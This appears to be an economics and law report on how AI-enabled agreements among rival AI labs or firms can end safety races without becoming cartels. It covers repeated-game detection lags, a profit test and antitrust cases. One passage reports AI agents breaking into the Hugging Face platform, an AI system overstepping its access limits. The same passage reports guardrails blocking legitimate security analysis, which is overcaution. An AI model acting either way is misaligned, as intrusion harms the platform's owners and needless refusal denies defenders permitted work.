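# Designing AI-enabled agreements that end races without creating cartels

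## Races, cartels and what AI adds to agreements

Rivals sometimes agree to limit how hard they compete, which can help or hurt everyone else. Such an agreement may end a race, in which each rival gains by rushing or cutting safety, whatever the others do, though all would be better off if all held back. Or it may create a cartel, which raises the rivals' joint profits by restricting competition, at the expense of people outside it. AI systems can help rivals write either kind of agreement, check that everyone keeps it and carry out penalties when someone does not, so tools built for an agreement to end a race could also be used by a cartel.

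An agreement's members are the parties to it, and its outsiders are everyone else it affects, such as buyers, employees, firms that would like to enter the market, and anyone who would suffer in an accident. Collusion is coordination among rivals against outsiders' interests, whether by open agreement or by tacit mutual adjustment. Secrecy is a poor test of collusion. A published price-fixing agreement costs buyers as much as a hidden one, and rivals can collude tacitly without communicating at all, as Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) explain in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission's competition department. Many writers nevertheless include secrecy in the definition. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe collusion as generally secretive, and *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) uses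 the phrase "covert or coordinated cooperation".

### A game with two developers

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each choose every quarter between restraint (slower development, more testing) and racing. The table gives their profits in arbitrary units, with A's first.

| | B restrains | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A earns 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A earns 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and earn 1 each when they could have earned 3 each by restraining. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Talking does not solve it because, as *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out, both players already know everything about the game, and each still gains by defecting whatever the other promises.

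The outcome can change if the developers face the same choice every quarter with no fixed end. Each could then restrain itself until it sees the other race, and race for good after that. Whether this rule sustains restraint depends on two quantities. The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, is the weight a developer puts on the next period's payoff relative to this period's; at d = 0.9, a profit of 10 next quarter is worth 9 now. The detection lag L is the number of periods a developer can cheat by racing before the other finds out and responds.

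Restraining forever is worth 3/(1 − d). Cheating pays 4 a period for L periods and 1 a period after that, which adds up to (4 − 3d^L)/(1 − d). So restraint is at least as good as cheating when

d^L ≥ 1/3.

With d = 0.9, the other developer must catch cheating within 10 periods to deter it. Restraint is worth 30, while cheating is worth about 29.5 with a lag of 10 periods and about 30.6 with a lag of 11. The longest lag that still deters cheating depends heavily on patience. A developer with d = 0.5, perhaps because it is close to running out of money, will cheat unless its rival catches it after a single period, while one with d = 0.99 won't cheat even if detection takes 109 periods.

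The 1/3 threshold is what a cheat gains over mutual restraint (4 − 3) divided by what a cheat gains over mutual racing (4 − 1). A larger payoff for cheating or a milder punishment raises the threshold.

Meeting the condition makes restraint possible but not certain. Both developers racing forever is still an equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing course alone.

### How well the game fits real races

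The race between AI laboratories is the obvious current example among firms. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he said he thought so. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, agreed but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange. By July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition acknowledging that no laboratory could slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The signatories' goal would require something like a pacing agreement, in which AI developers slow or pause frontier development (work on the most capable models) under stated conditions.

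The United States and China are an example of a race between states. Axios reports that American laboratories and policymakers fear that slowing alone would hand China the lead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this reasoning, which it sets out as a payoff matrix where racing is each side's best move whatever the other does. It argues that the matrix overstates the benefits of winning, understates the dangers of racing, and leaves out that racing makes the opponent more likely to race.

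If that objection is right, the rivals are in a different game. Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar conclusion with a formal model of two firms whose research raises the chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low relative to the profit from continuing, each firm keeps developing regardless of what its rival does. When the risk is high, each firm prefers to stop if and only if the other stops too. Reassurance would then serve much of the purpose that punishment serves in the table above.

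A race can also fail to be a prisoner's dilemma because both players do better by racing than by both holding back. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both choose the unsafe option earn 2 each per round, while two who both choose the safe option earn 1 each. The dilemma appears only when the risk accumulates across rounds. Over the whole race, two safe players expect 59 each, while two unsafe players expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding the accumulated risk, so mutual safety pays more once that risk passes about 13%. Anyone who wants to show that a real race is worth ending therefore has to make a case about the size of the risk, which informed people tend to disagree about.

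The detection lag survives in richer models. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let each of two firms pick a development speed between 0 and 1 while safety research advances at a fixed speed g. Disaster can strike only when the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety. A firm's own capability raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's capability lowers it at rate β. "Pacing" means both firms moving at speed g. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous it is to race from the point where capability and safety are level:

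- Below (1 − g)(α − β), no equilibrium sustains pacing, however quickly the firms detect cheating.
- From (1 − g)α upwards, pacing is an equilibrium at any lag, because the danger alone is enough to deter racing.
- In between, and provided the risk never climbs above the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium only if the lag is no longer than a critical value.

If the hazard is the same at every distance beyond the safety threshold, the middle condition has the same form as d^L ≥ 1/3, with a different fraction on the right. Using the growth, discounting and safety-speed values from one of the paper's illustrations, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1, the longest tolerable detection lag is about 0.27 units of model time for a hazard of 0.75 and about 0.61 for a hazard of 0.9. The payoffs are stipulated, so these lags should not be converted into weeks, but they show that firms facing a greater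 hazard can tolerate slower detection.

The small game understates the harm from late detection. In the table, a cheat drops back to earning 1 as soon as its rival responds. In the Fudenberg and Koh model, it keeps the lead it built in secret, so late detection doesn't undo the advantage. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using embedded evaluators, outside experts who track a firm's unreleased models, to detect cheating sooner.

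Faster detection is not always better, however. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, each firm is unsure whether its rival is rational enough ever to stop. If a firm can quickly detect that its rival has stopped, it loses little by waiting for proof before stopping itself. At middling levels of trust, an increase in transparency can therefore destroy the equilibrium in which both stop early, and only a further increase restores it.

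### The same game with prices

The same game also describes two sellers who each choose between a high price and a low price. If both charge the high price, each earns 3. If one undercuts the other, it takes most of the customers and earns 4 while the other earns 0. If both charge the low price, each earns 1. By the same arithmetic, the sellers can hold the high price so long as d^L is at least 1/3.

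Competition economists use this model to explain how cartels survive. In the version Ivaldi and colleagues present, two firms share a monopoly profit, a firm that undercuts takes all of it for one period, and a price war then eliminates profits permanently. The firms can sustain the high price if the discount factor is at least 1/2. The formula from the race game gives the same answer, because undercutting earns a firm half the monopoly profit more than sharing would, and the full monopoly profit more than the price war would. With n firms the threshold is 1 − 1/n, so collusion gets harder as the number of competitors grows. For the same reason, a race among many developers is harder to stop than a race between two.

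The difference lies with the outsiders. The figures for them below are invented for illustration, based on the assumptions that the danger from a technology depends on whoever is furthest ahead and that buyers choose the cheaper seller.

| What the members do | Members' payoffs | Outsiders' payoff when members choose how fast to develop | Outsiders' payoff when members choose a price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
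| Both hold back | 3, 3 | 0 | −5 |
| Only one holds back | 0, 4 | −5 | 0 |
| Neither holds back | 1, 1 | −5 | 0 |

Mutual restraint raises members' payoffs from 1 each to 3 each whether they are choosing speed or price. The total for everyone rises from −3 to 6 with restraint on speed, but falls from 2 to 1 with restraint on price. A mechanism that takes in only members' moves and payoffs, and is designed to get them from 1 each to 3 each, will therefore work equally well for a safety pact and a price ring. A cleverer mechanism with the same inputs would not solve this problem.

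This is why economists who study races and economists who study cartels give opposite advice about L, and both are right. Fudenberg and Koh want rivals to see each other's progress sooner. Ivaldi and colleagues list frequent interaction and market transparency among the conditions that make collusion easier, in line with a view of detection that goes back to George Stigler's 1964 work.

Real agreements will also be harder to sort than the table implies. A pacing agreement may lower the risk to the public while keeping better products off the market or protecting the firms already in front, so both outsider columns would apply. Critics of government intervention in the AI race already say that it could mainly protect incumbents and their rents (income above what competition would allow).

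### What AI adds

Any agreement among rivals, good or bad, needs terms that define what counts as holding back, a way to detect breaches, and a response that makes them unprofitable.

AI agents can help negotiate the terms of an agreement. Hammond and colleagues note that AI systems could search a larger space of possible settlements than human negotiators do, and could act as mediators. This matters most with many parties. Ivaldi and colleagues observe that a larger group of firms finds it harder to settle on an obvious price and division of the market without talking, especially when the firms differ in size. A fairly direct inference from the theory is that if software makes settling these terms easier, having many competitors protects buyers less than it used to.

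AI helps with detection by making verification easier, so that a party can more readily show another that it has kept an agreed term. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes certification systems that would make, check and revoke claims about an AI agent, such as which tools it can use or how much autonomy its owner has given it. Better verification shortens L in the game.

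Credible commitments can achieve the most, because they can remove the need for repetition. A commitment device is a mechanism, such as a contract, program or chip feature, that binds a party to act as promised. Suppose developer A can bind itself to restrain if and only if B restrains. B then gets 3 if it restrains and 1 if it races, so it restrains even if the two will never meet again. An unconditional promise by A would not work, because B would race and get 4. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* notes that one-sided conditional commitments have typically been hard to build, because a party must bind itself to a complicated pattern of behaviour. Programs that run a contract automatically make this easier. Chan and colleagues imagine agents that run AI companies and commit not to build systems past certain capability thresholds without adequate safeguards, so long as others do the same.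 They acknowledge that a program can only act on facts that reach it in reliable digital form, and that a user who regrets a commitment built into an agent may be able to switch the agent off.

A shared intermediary can supply all of these at once by holding the information, running the checks and triggering the response. Each party can also act through its own AI. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models a prisoner's dilemma in which a user acts through an AI with visible limits on what it will do. Because the other side can see those limits, it can trust the AI to cooperate without knowing the user's motives. Current practice falls short of this. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, a standard for communication between AI agents, requires an agent to publish a card with its provider, capabilities and security requirements, but the card does not certify how the agent will behave.

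So far, there is stronger evidence that AI sustains harmful coordination among rivals than useful coordination. German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017, and Hammond and colleagues report research that found margins were up by 28% in markets with two stations. The researchers inferred collusion from margins and did not observe an agreement, but their data came from real stations and customers. The same report cites a simulation of useful coordination in which 15 language models had to share fisheries, pastures and the capacity to absorb pollution. Even the best models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs. That test dates from 2024 and today's models are far more capable, so it is weak evidence about what they would do.

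Chan and colleagues also warn that, even when everything works, better cooperation among agents could come at the expense of those outside the coalition, including people less able to use the technology.

### The safeguards

Because members' payoffs cannot separate a race-ending agreement from a cartel, a safeguard has to draw on something beyond them. A designer meets the choices roughly in this order:

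1. Estimate the harm that the agreement would prevent and the extra profit it would bring its members.
2. Check the agreement against competition law, the ground of the 2026 dispute over pacing AI development.
3. Build commitment devices that can enforce safety terms, which limit a source of harm, and cannot enforce market terms, which limit price, output, customers, wages or entry.
4. Verify compliance without revealing anything else that rivals could use.
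5. Choose an intermediary that will not become a hub, through which rivals coordinate without dealing directly with one another.
6. Make the mechanism resistant to side deals, the hidden agreements that some participants make to defeat its purpose.
7. Publish the terms in a form that informs outsiders and does not help rivals watch each other.
8. Give outsiders seats, and powers to go with them.
9. Set an expiry date and rules for renegotiation.
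10. Test the mechanism before anyone relies on it, and monitor it afterwards.

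## Deciding whether an agreement cures a harm or raises profits

An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people who are not party to the decision that causes it. Factory smoke is the usual example: the factory and its customers settle on a price, and the neighbours breathe the smoke. Rivals who agree to cut an externality create a gain by removing harm, while rivals who agree to raise prices take their gain from buyers. Either agreement can pay its members, as the two-developer game showed, so a designer has to trace where the gain comes from. Four questions do most of the work:

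1. What harm falls on outsiders, and how large would it be without the agreement?
2. Does the term act on that harm, or on output?
3. Who pays for the term, and who gains from it?
4. Would a rule that restricts competition less do the same job?

The distinction between harm and output comes from an old argument about taxes. In *Externalities and Corrective Taxes*, Plott argued that a tax to correct for smoke should fall on the smoke. Economists had long assumed that it should fall on the factory's product, which he argued is right only under fairly restrictive conditions. A factory taxed on its product can lower its bill only by making less, but one taxed on its smoke can also fit a filter. Similarly, an agreement that limits output gives members no reason to make each unit safer.

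### A market with a harmful product

Suppose three firms sell the same product at a price P = 120 − Q, where Q is their total output. Each unit costs 20 to make and does harm h to other people. If each firm chooses its own output, taking the others' output as given, each makes 25 units. Total output is 75, the price is 45 and joint profit is 1,875. A cartel would instead maximise joint profit by making 50 units in total, which would raise the price to 70 and joint profit to 2,500.

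Total welfare is the firms' profit plus buyers' surplus (the amount by which buyers value the product above its price) minus the harm. It is 4,687.5 − 75h under competition and 3,750 − 50h under the cartel, so the cartel raises total welfare if h exceeds 37.5.

In 1969 the economist James Buchanan pointed out that firms with market power produce too little and firms that ignore the harm they do produce too much, so the two errors can offset each other. The best real example is probably oil. Asker, Collard-Wexler and colleagues estimate in *Two Wrongs Can Sometimes Make a Right* that the market power of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, kept over 67 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide out of the air between 1970 and 2021. They value this at $4,073 billion, or about $61 a tonne, and find that it outweighs the welfare loss from distorted production. That finding depends on the value they put on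 carbon, and Buchanan's argument doesn't show that a cartel is a good way to reduce the harm.

Suppose the harm h is 40, just above the threshold, and the firms could adopt a safety measure that costs 10 a unit and cuts the harm to 10.

| With h = 40 | Output | Price | Firms' profit | Buyers' surplus | Harm | Total welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No agreement | 75 | 45 | 1,875 | 2,813 | 3,000 | 1,688 |
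| Cartel | 50 | 70 | 2,500 | 1,250 | 2,000 | 1,750 |
| Safety term | 67.5 | 52.5 | 1,519 | 2,278 | 675 | 3,122 |
| Safety term plus cartel output | 45 | 75 | 2,025 | 1,013 | 450 | 2,588 |

The cartel barely improves on having no agreement. Even the best possible limit on output, 60 units, would raise total welfare only to 1,800, because each unit of harm avoided that way means one less unit of useful product. The safety term raises it to 3,122. The two agreements also differ in who gains and who loses. Under the cartel, buyers lose 1,563 and the firms gain 625. Under the safety term, buyers lose 534, the firms lose 356, and the people who suffer the harm gain 2,325.

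An agreement may not be necessary. If a government charged each firm for the harm it does, every firm would adopt the safety measure on its own, since spending 10 would save 30 in charges. Total welfare would be 3,000. If the government instead charged 40 on every unit, however safely it was made, no firm would adopt the measure. Output would fall to 45 and total welfare would stay at 1,688, because three firms with some market power already hold output down and the charge would cut it too far. O'Reilly's *Market Structure and Externalities*, a textbook section, shows more generally that a tax equal to the harm brings a competitive market to the best outcome, but not a noncompetitive one. A regulator could also require the safety measure, which would bring total welfare to 3,122 without the rivals meeting. So the case for an agreement is strongest where nobody can impose a charge or a rule,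 as between states, or where the law is too slow.

### When firms would sign the safety term

No firm adopts the measure alone, because its profit would fall from 625 to 306 while each rival's would rise to 756. If the three firms cared only about profit, they wouldn't adopt it together either, because their joint profit would fall by 356.

The firms may bear some of the harm themselves, through accidents, lawsuits or lost public trust. The safety term avoids 2,325 of harm, so the firms gain from it only if they bear more than 356/2,325 of the harm, or about 15%. (The figure is about 19% if they take their own share of the harm into account when choosing output.) Above that level, they still need an agreement. Even if the three firms bore all the harm, a firm that adopted the measure alone would gain only 208 from avoided harm and lose 319 in profit. The safety term ends this prisoner's dilemma,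 which is the same one as in the two-developer game.

### The profit test

These figures suggest a simple test of an agreement: would it raise members' joint profit before anyone counts the harm it avoids?

Let Δπ be the change in members' joint profit, ΔH the harm the agreement avoids, and s the share of the harm that members bear. Members are willing to sign when

Δπ + s·ΔH > 0.

If Δπ is positive, members would sign even if there were no harm to avoid, so their support for the agreement is no evidence that the harm is real. If Δπ is negative, they must expect to avoid enough harm to make up for the lost profit. Since s cannot exceed 1, their signatures imply that they believe the avoided harm is larger than the profit they give up. (They may have other reasons, such as heading off a tougher law, which a designer should rule out.)

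In the example, the cartel raises profit by 625 and the safety term lowers it by 356. The two together raise profit by 150, so the test also detects a cartel that adopts a safety term as cover.

A more careful cartel could pass this test. If the firms adopted the safety measure and secretly cut total output to about 57.2, their profit would be 1,875, the same as with no agreement, but total welfare would be 181 lower than with the safety term alone. Prices can help a designer detect the cut. The safety measure adds 10 to the cost of a unit, and the safety term alone raises the price by 7.5. With the hidden cut, the price rises by nearly 18, which is hard to explain by a cost of 10. If a designer treats any price rise above 10 as suspicious, the firms can cut output only to 65, and the welfare loss shrinks to 34. The right threshold varies because firms in some markets normally raise prices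 by more than their costs increase. Where products improve quickly, buyers may also be harmed by a later or worse product instead of a higher price.

A good agreement can also fail the profit test. Suppose each of three firms spends 200 a year rushing to release new versions before the others. The rush causes accidents and gives no firm a lasting advantage, because the others rush too. An agreement to stop would raise joint profit by 600 a year and leave price and output unchanged, so buyers would lose nothing unless the rush was also improving the product. When an agreement fails the test, it therefore needs a second check of whether the extra profit comes from ending wasteful spending, which is legitimate, or from higher prices, which is not.

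### When safety costs keep newcomers out

The test can clear a bad agreement if it uses the wrong baseline. Suppose a fourth firm could enter the market by spending 350. With no agreement it would earn 400 and enter, and the joint profit of the first three firms would fall from 1,875 to 1,200. If the safety term binds everyone, the fourth firm would earn only 324 and stay out, leaving the first three with 1,519. The term appears to cost them 356 compared with today's profit, but it raises their profit by 319 compared with what they would earn if the fourth firm entered.

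The motive doesn't determine whether the agreement is good for society. When the harm is 40 a unit (h = 40), the safety term is far better for society than four firms with no safety measure. If the harm were only 5 a unit and the measure removed all of it at a cost of 10 a unit, the incumbents would gain the same 319, but total welfare would fall from 4,050 to 3,797. A designer should compare members' profit under the agreement with a forecast that includes likely entrants, and check that the measure costs less than the harm it removes.

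Exempting newcomers from the safety measure would raise total harm from 675 to 1,520. The fourth firm would enter, undercut the others and earn 676, selling 26 units that each cause a harm of 40.

Many real safety costs are fixed, such as the cost of testing a model once before release, and fixed costs burden a small firm more than per-unit costs do. They also make the exclusion of small firms harder to detect, since they may never show up in the price.

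### The 1969 smog settlement

The US government had encouraged carmakers to work together on devices that reduce exhaust pollution. In 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had used this cooperation to hinder and delay such devices as far back as 1953, as Time's *Autos* reported that year. The government also charged them with eliminating competition in buying patents on the equipment from other inventors, according to the court's opinion on the settlement, *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (C.D. Cal. 1970).

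If the allegation was right, this was a safety agreement in name only, because its members held back the remedy instead of the pollution. In the three-firm market, the equivalent would be agreeing not to adopt the safety measure. If regulators or buyers would otherwise have pushed all three firms into adopting it, the agreement would save the firms 356 and cost everyone else 1,791, and the profit test would catch it.

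Nobody proved the allegation, however. A grand jury investigated for 18 months and returned no indictment, and the companies settled without a trial or an admission. In the private lawsuits that followed, the plaintiffs conceded that proof of any specific delay was not at issue, as *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* records. The case is better evidence of how a court order can separate useful from harmful cooperation than of what the carmakers did.

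The original order barred the companies from sharing confidential emissions technology and from taking joint positions before regulators, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). A narrower revised order, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), prohibited agreements to restrain the development of pollution-control devices or delay their installation, but explicitly allowed otherwise lawful joint research on them. Companies could file joint statements with regulators but could not agree to withhold individual ones. They also had to send the Justice Department a copy of any agreement that restricted publicity about their research.

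### The 2021 car-emissions decision

Diesel cars can remove nitrogen oxides from their exhaust with a fluid called AdBlue. Between 2009 and 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group coordinated the size of their AdBlue tanks and the distance a car could travel between refills. IAAF's *European Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition* (2021) reports that the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in 2021, while Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission had never before fined companies solely for restricting technical development, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Competition & Regulatory Newsletter* (2021).

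The law already limited nitrogen oxide emissions, and Margrethe Vestager, then head of competition policy at the Commission, said the companies had the technology to go further. They avoided competing to do so. Smaller tanks save money and space, so members stood to gain at the expense of people who breathe exhaust. The Commission found the conduct capable of limiting competition on cleaner exhausts, which is a weaker claim than that it measurably increased pollution. BMW Group's *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* maintains that BMW's tanks were always well above the agreed sizes, and that the Commission recognised this.

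The most useful document for a designer is the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), a letter setting out which parts of the carmakers' cooperation the Commission's competition department saw no reason to pursue, and why. They include:

- **Joint software for dosing AdBlue.** Each carmaker still fitted it to its own models, and nothing suggested that the shared platform made cleaning less effective.
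- **A standard filler neck.** Drivers could use any bottle or pump, which cut costs without affecting cleaning.
- **Shared quality requirements for parts.** These were minimums, and each carmaker could set stricter ones.
- **Planning for refill stations.** Carmakers could discuss it as long as they shared their demand data only in anonymous and aggregated form.

Members of the cleared arrangements could still exceed the common standard. In the condemned one, members coordinated on a feature where they could have competed to pollute less. A safety floor that members can exceed is therefore much less suspicious than a ceiling, and a designer can usually tell from a term's wording which one it creates.

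The Commission fined carmakers again in 2025, over recycling. Euronews (2025) reports that it also fined the European carmakers' association €500,000 for organising many of the meetings.

### The 1971 ban on broadcast cigarette advertising

Cigarette advertising is harder to classify, because the product's harm was real and the companies were willing to accept the restriction. Speaking for the industry in the Senate on 22 July 1969 (Middle Tennessee State University, *Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969*), Joseph Cullman of Philip Morris said the nine US cigarette makers would leave television and radio by September 1970, or by the end of 1969 if the broadcasters agreed. Time's *Tobacco* reported that the companies also asked for antitrust protection, because they feared that broadcasters, who earned about $225 million a year from the advertisements, would sue them for collusion.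 Congress instead passed a ban, which took effect in January 1971.

Much of this advertising won smokers from rival brands, so each company had to match the others' spending. A ban could therefore save all of them money, and the profit test would flag it. But ending a wasteful race also saves companies money, so the savings alone don't show that a ban works like a cartel. If the advertisements also recruited new smokers, a ban would have been good for public health, and the evidence for that would be a fall in smoking.

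The evidence that banning cigarette advertising on television reduced smoking is weak. Time noted that British sales dipped after a 1965 ban and then climbed to new highs. In the United States, smoking per person rose slightly after the ban there and only later declined. *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban* (Eckard, 1991) finds that the US ban weakened competition. Studies of tobacco share prices disagree about whether the companies profited, and any saving on advertising was temporary. *The impact of advertising regulation on industry* finds that the industry's advertising spending fell sharply but passed its old level within five years.

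The ban took cigarette advertisements off the air, but it also ended the anti-smoking messages that broadcasters had been obliged to carry since 1967, which had helped outsiders. A less restrictive rule was available, since the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) suggested in 1969 that broadcasters keep giving the messages free time. A magazine from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, later called the ban an example of "industry's using regulation for its own purposes". That may be unfair to the legislators, but the companies no longer had to pay for broadcast advertising or compete with the anti-smoking messages.

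The tobacco industry asked for a broader antitrust exemption as part of a proposed settlement in 1997. FTC staff concluded that the exemption could lead to substantial increases in cigarette prices and industry profits. Buchanan's argument applies here, since higher cigarette prices reduce smoking. A tax would have the same effect on smokers, but the extra money would go to the public instead of the industry.

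### Is slowing AI a safety term or an output cut?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei urged AI companies and the US government to "pace the frontier", and critics quickly called the idea a cartel.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes the economic case against an agreement to pace AI development. Racing forces AI companies to spend heavily on training, and pacing would let them spend less without fear that a competitor would overtake them. The article notes that OpenAI's costs grew faster than its record revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Safety rules would cost established firms less, relative to their size, than newcomers, and might suppress the free, openly available models that undercut the established firms. Losing those models could also make outsiders less safe. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used an open model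 to analyse the attack because the guardrails on Anthropic's models got in the way.

Some competition policy specialists are also wary. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts, pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), which is sympathetic to cooperation, acknowledges that a pause "may be construed as an output restriction".

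Hua and Belfield (2021), however, argue in *AI & Antitrust* that competing companies probably have to cooperate to develop AI safely. Some of the proposals they examine would hardly look like cartels, because they would require companies to give up a large part of their profits or effectively shut down. A limit on pace also acts on the danger more directly than the output cut in the three-firm example. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing prevents disaster by keeping capability level with safety. Companies that agreed to such a limit could still sell their existing models and compete on price.

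Both sides have a point, because frontier development creates the danger and is also how companies make better products. It is therefore more useful to judge an agreement term by term. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* describes a scheme in which companies pay a third party to test models for dangerous capabilities, tell each other about failures, and pause certain work until they meet safety conditions. Other companies would also pause similar models and hold back related research. The table applies the four questions to terms that a pacing agreement might contain.

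| Term | What it acts on | Main worry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause work on a model that fails a danger test, until safeguards pass | The harm | Members could set the test so that newcomers fail it |
| Hold back research on a dangerous capability | The harm, if the research would spread it | Newcomers may need the research to catch up |
| Delay every new release by six months | Output, including harmless products | Buyers lose better products with no gain in safety |
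| Cap each company's spending on development | Costs, and output indirectly | Members save money whether or not the danger falls |
| Set minimum prices or divide customers | Price and output | No link to the danger at all |

The profit test gives an awkward result for the pause itself. If it saves the leading companies a lot of training costs, their willingness to sign is weak evidence of the danger, however sincere they are. A designer could make it stronger evidence by requiring members to spend what they save on safety research and publish the results. Signing would then bring no immediate saving, so the companies that still wanted to sign would more likely be the ones that took the danger seriously. Members might still gain from weaker competition later, so the agreement would still need a check on prices and entry.

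The hardest trade-off is how to treat newcomers. The American Conservative compares Amodei's proposal to a plan by Gerard Swope, president of General Electric during the Depression. Swope's plan, which influenced the industry codes of the 1930s, would have covered only firms with at least 50 employees. Exempting small firms keeps the market open to newcomers, but a small AI firm may come close to the frontier, and then the danger returns, as it did when the fourth firm skipped the safety measure. A threshold based on what a model can do would exempt most newcomers but still cover a small company that builds a dangerous model.

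## Checking the agreement against competition law

An agreement can end a real harm and still be illegal. The three-firm example added up gains and losses for everyone, including the people who suffered the harm. US courts instead look mainly at how an agreement affects competition, and rivals who agree to slow down are agreeing to compete less.

### How US law sorts agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so the courts read this as banning only unreasonable restraints. They have two main ways of deciding which restraints are unreasonable.

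Courts condemn some agreements *per se*, which means without considering their purpose or effects. These are agreements that almost always do harm, such as those to fix prices, rig bids, divide markets or limit output. The plaintiff has to prove only that rivals made such an agreement. The rivals cannot defend themselves by showing that they meant well or that their prices were fair.

Courts judge most other agreements, including joint research, by the *rule of reason*. The Supreme Court described the usual steps in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018). The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition in some market. The defendants can then point to a benefit to competition, such as a product that none of them could have made alone. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would bring the same benefit.

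Holland & Knight, a law firm that analysed AI pacing agreements in 2026, expects the choice between these methods to decide the outcome of a case. Rivals sometimes escape per se condemnation because their product could not exist without cooperation. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football because teams cannot play each other without agreeing on rules, but it still ruled against the NCAA.

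Courts have been reluctant to accept safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended an ethics rule that stopped its members from bidding against each other on price. It argued that low bids would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It said that an exception for dangerous products would amount to repealing the Act, since cars, drugs, aircraft parts and many other products can also hurt people.

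*Professional Engineers* matters even when a court applies the rule of reason, because defendants must justify the agreement by its benefits to competition. In the three-firm market, the safety term cost buyers 534 and prevented 2,325 of harm to other people. A court following the decision would count the cost to buyers but probably not the prevented harm. The firms could argue that the safety measure made the product better, but that argument only works if buyers care about the harm the measure prevents.

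In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Nicholas Felstead (2026) of the Center for Law & AI Risk sees some merit in the argument that frontier AI is different. He writes that its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not parties to any transaction, so a court might be more charitable towards a monitored pause that follows a failed test. A designer shouldn't rely on this, because bad engineering can also kill people outside the transaction, and that did not persuade the Court in 1978.

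If an agreement violates antitrust law, the Justice Department can bring criminal charges, the FTC and state attorneys general can sue, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. A company's lawyers therefore have to worry about more than the views of whoever currently runs the federal agencies.

European Union law is more permissive. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and concerted practices (coordination that stops short of an agreement) whose object or effect is to restrict competition. An agreement is exempt if it improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, contains only the restrictions needed to achieve that benefit, and leaves substantial competition in the market. In 1999 the European Commission used these conditions to clear an agreement among washing-machine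 makers to stop selling their least energy-efficient models. It counted cleaner air as a benefit and estimated that society would gain more than seven times what buyers paid in higher prices. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines, benefits to the wider public count only if the people who benefit overlap substantially with the product's buyers. A pause that prevented a catastrophe would meet that condition more easily than most agreements, since it would protect buyers too, but its members would still have to show that nothing less restrictive would work.

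### Four versions of coordinated pausing

The previous section analysed a scheme in which AI companies commission tests of their models and pause work when a model fails. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed this scheme, called coordinated pausing, in 2023 and described four ways to organise it. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* considers how US antitrust law would treat each one.

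| Version | What developers commit to | Felstead's reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing, though they face public pressure to pause | Little concern, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with each other to test, notify and pause | Considerable risk of per se condemnation as a limit on output |
| Common auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, under which each pauses if its own or another developer's model fails | Easier to defend, but one company's failure still cuts another's output |
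| Legal requirement | Obeying a law or regulation | No violation |

A voluntary pause can come close to being an agreement. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Felstead's paper points out that a company can stop competing on its own, but the other project presumably has to consent to being helped. Once the two settle the details, they may have an illegal agreement.

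Using a common auditor seems to avoid the competition law problem, since no rival signs a contract with another. If the auditor applied objective tests and had no discretion, the developers could also argue for the rule of reason by analogy with sports teams, which need shared rules. The analogy seems economically weak to me, because developers have sold frontier models for years without any shared rule about pausing.

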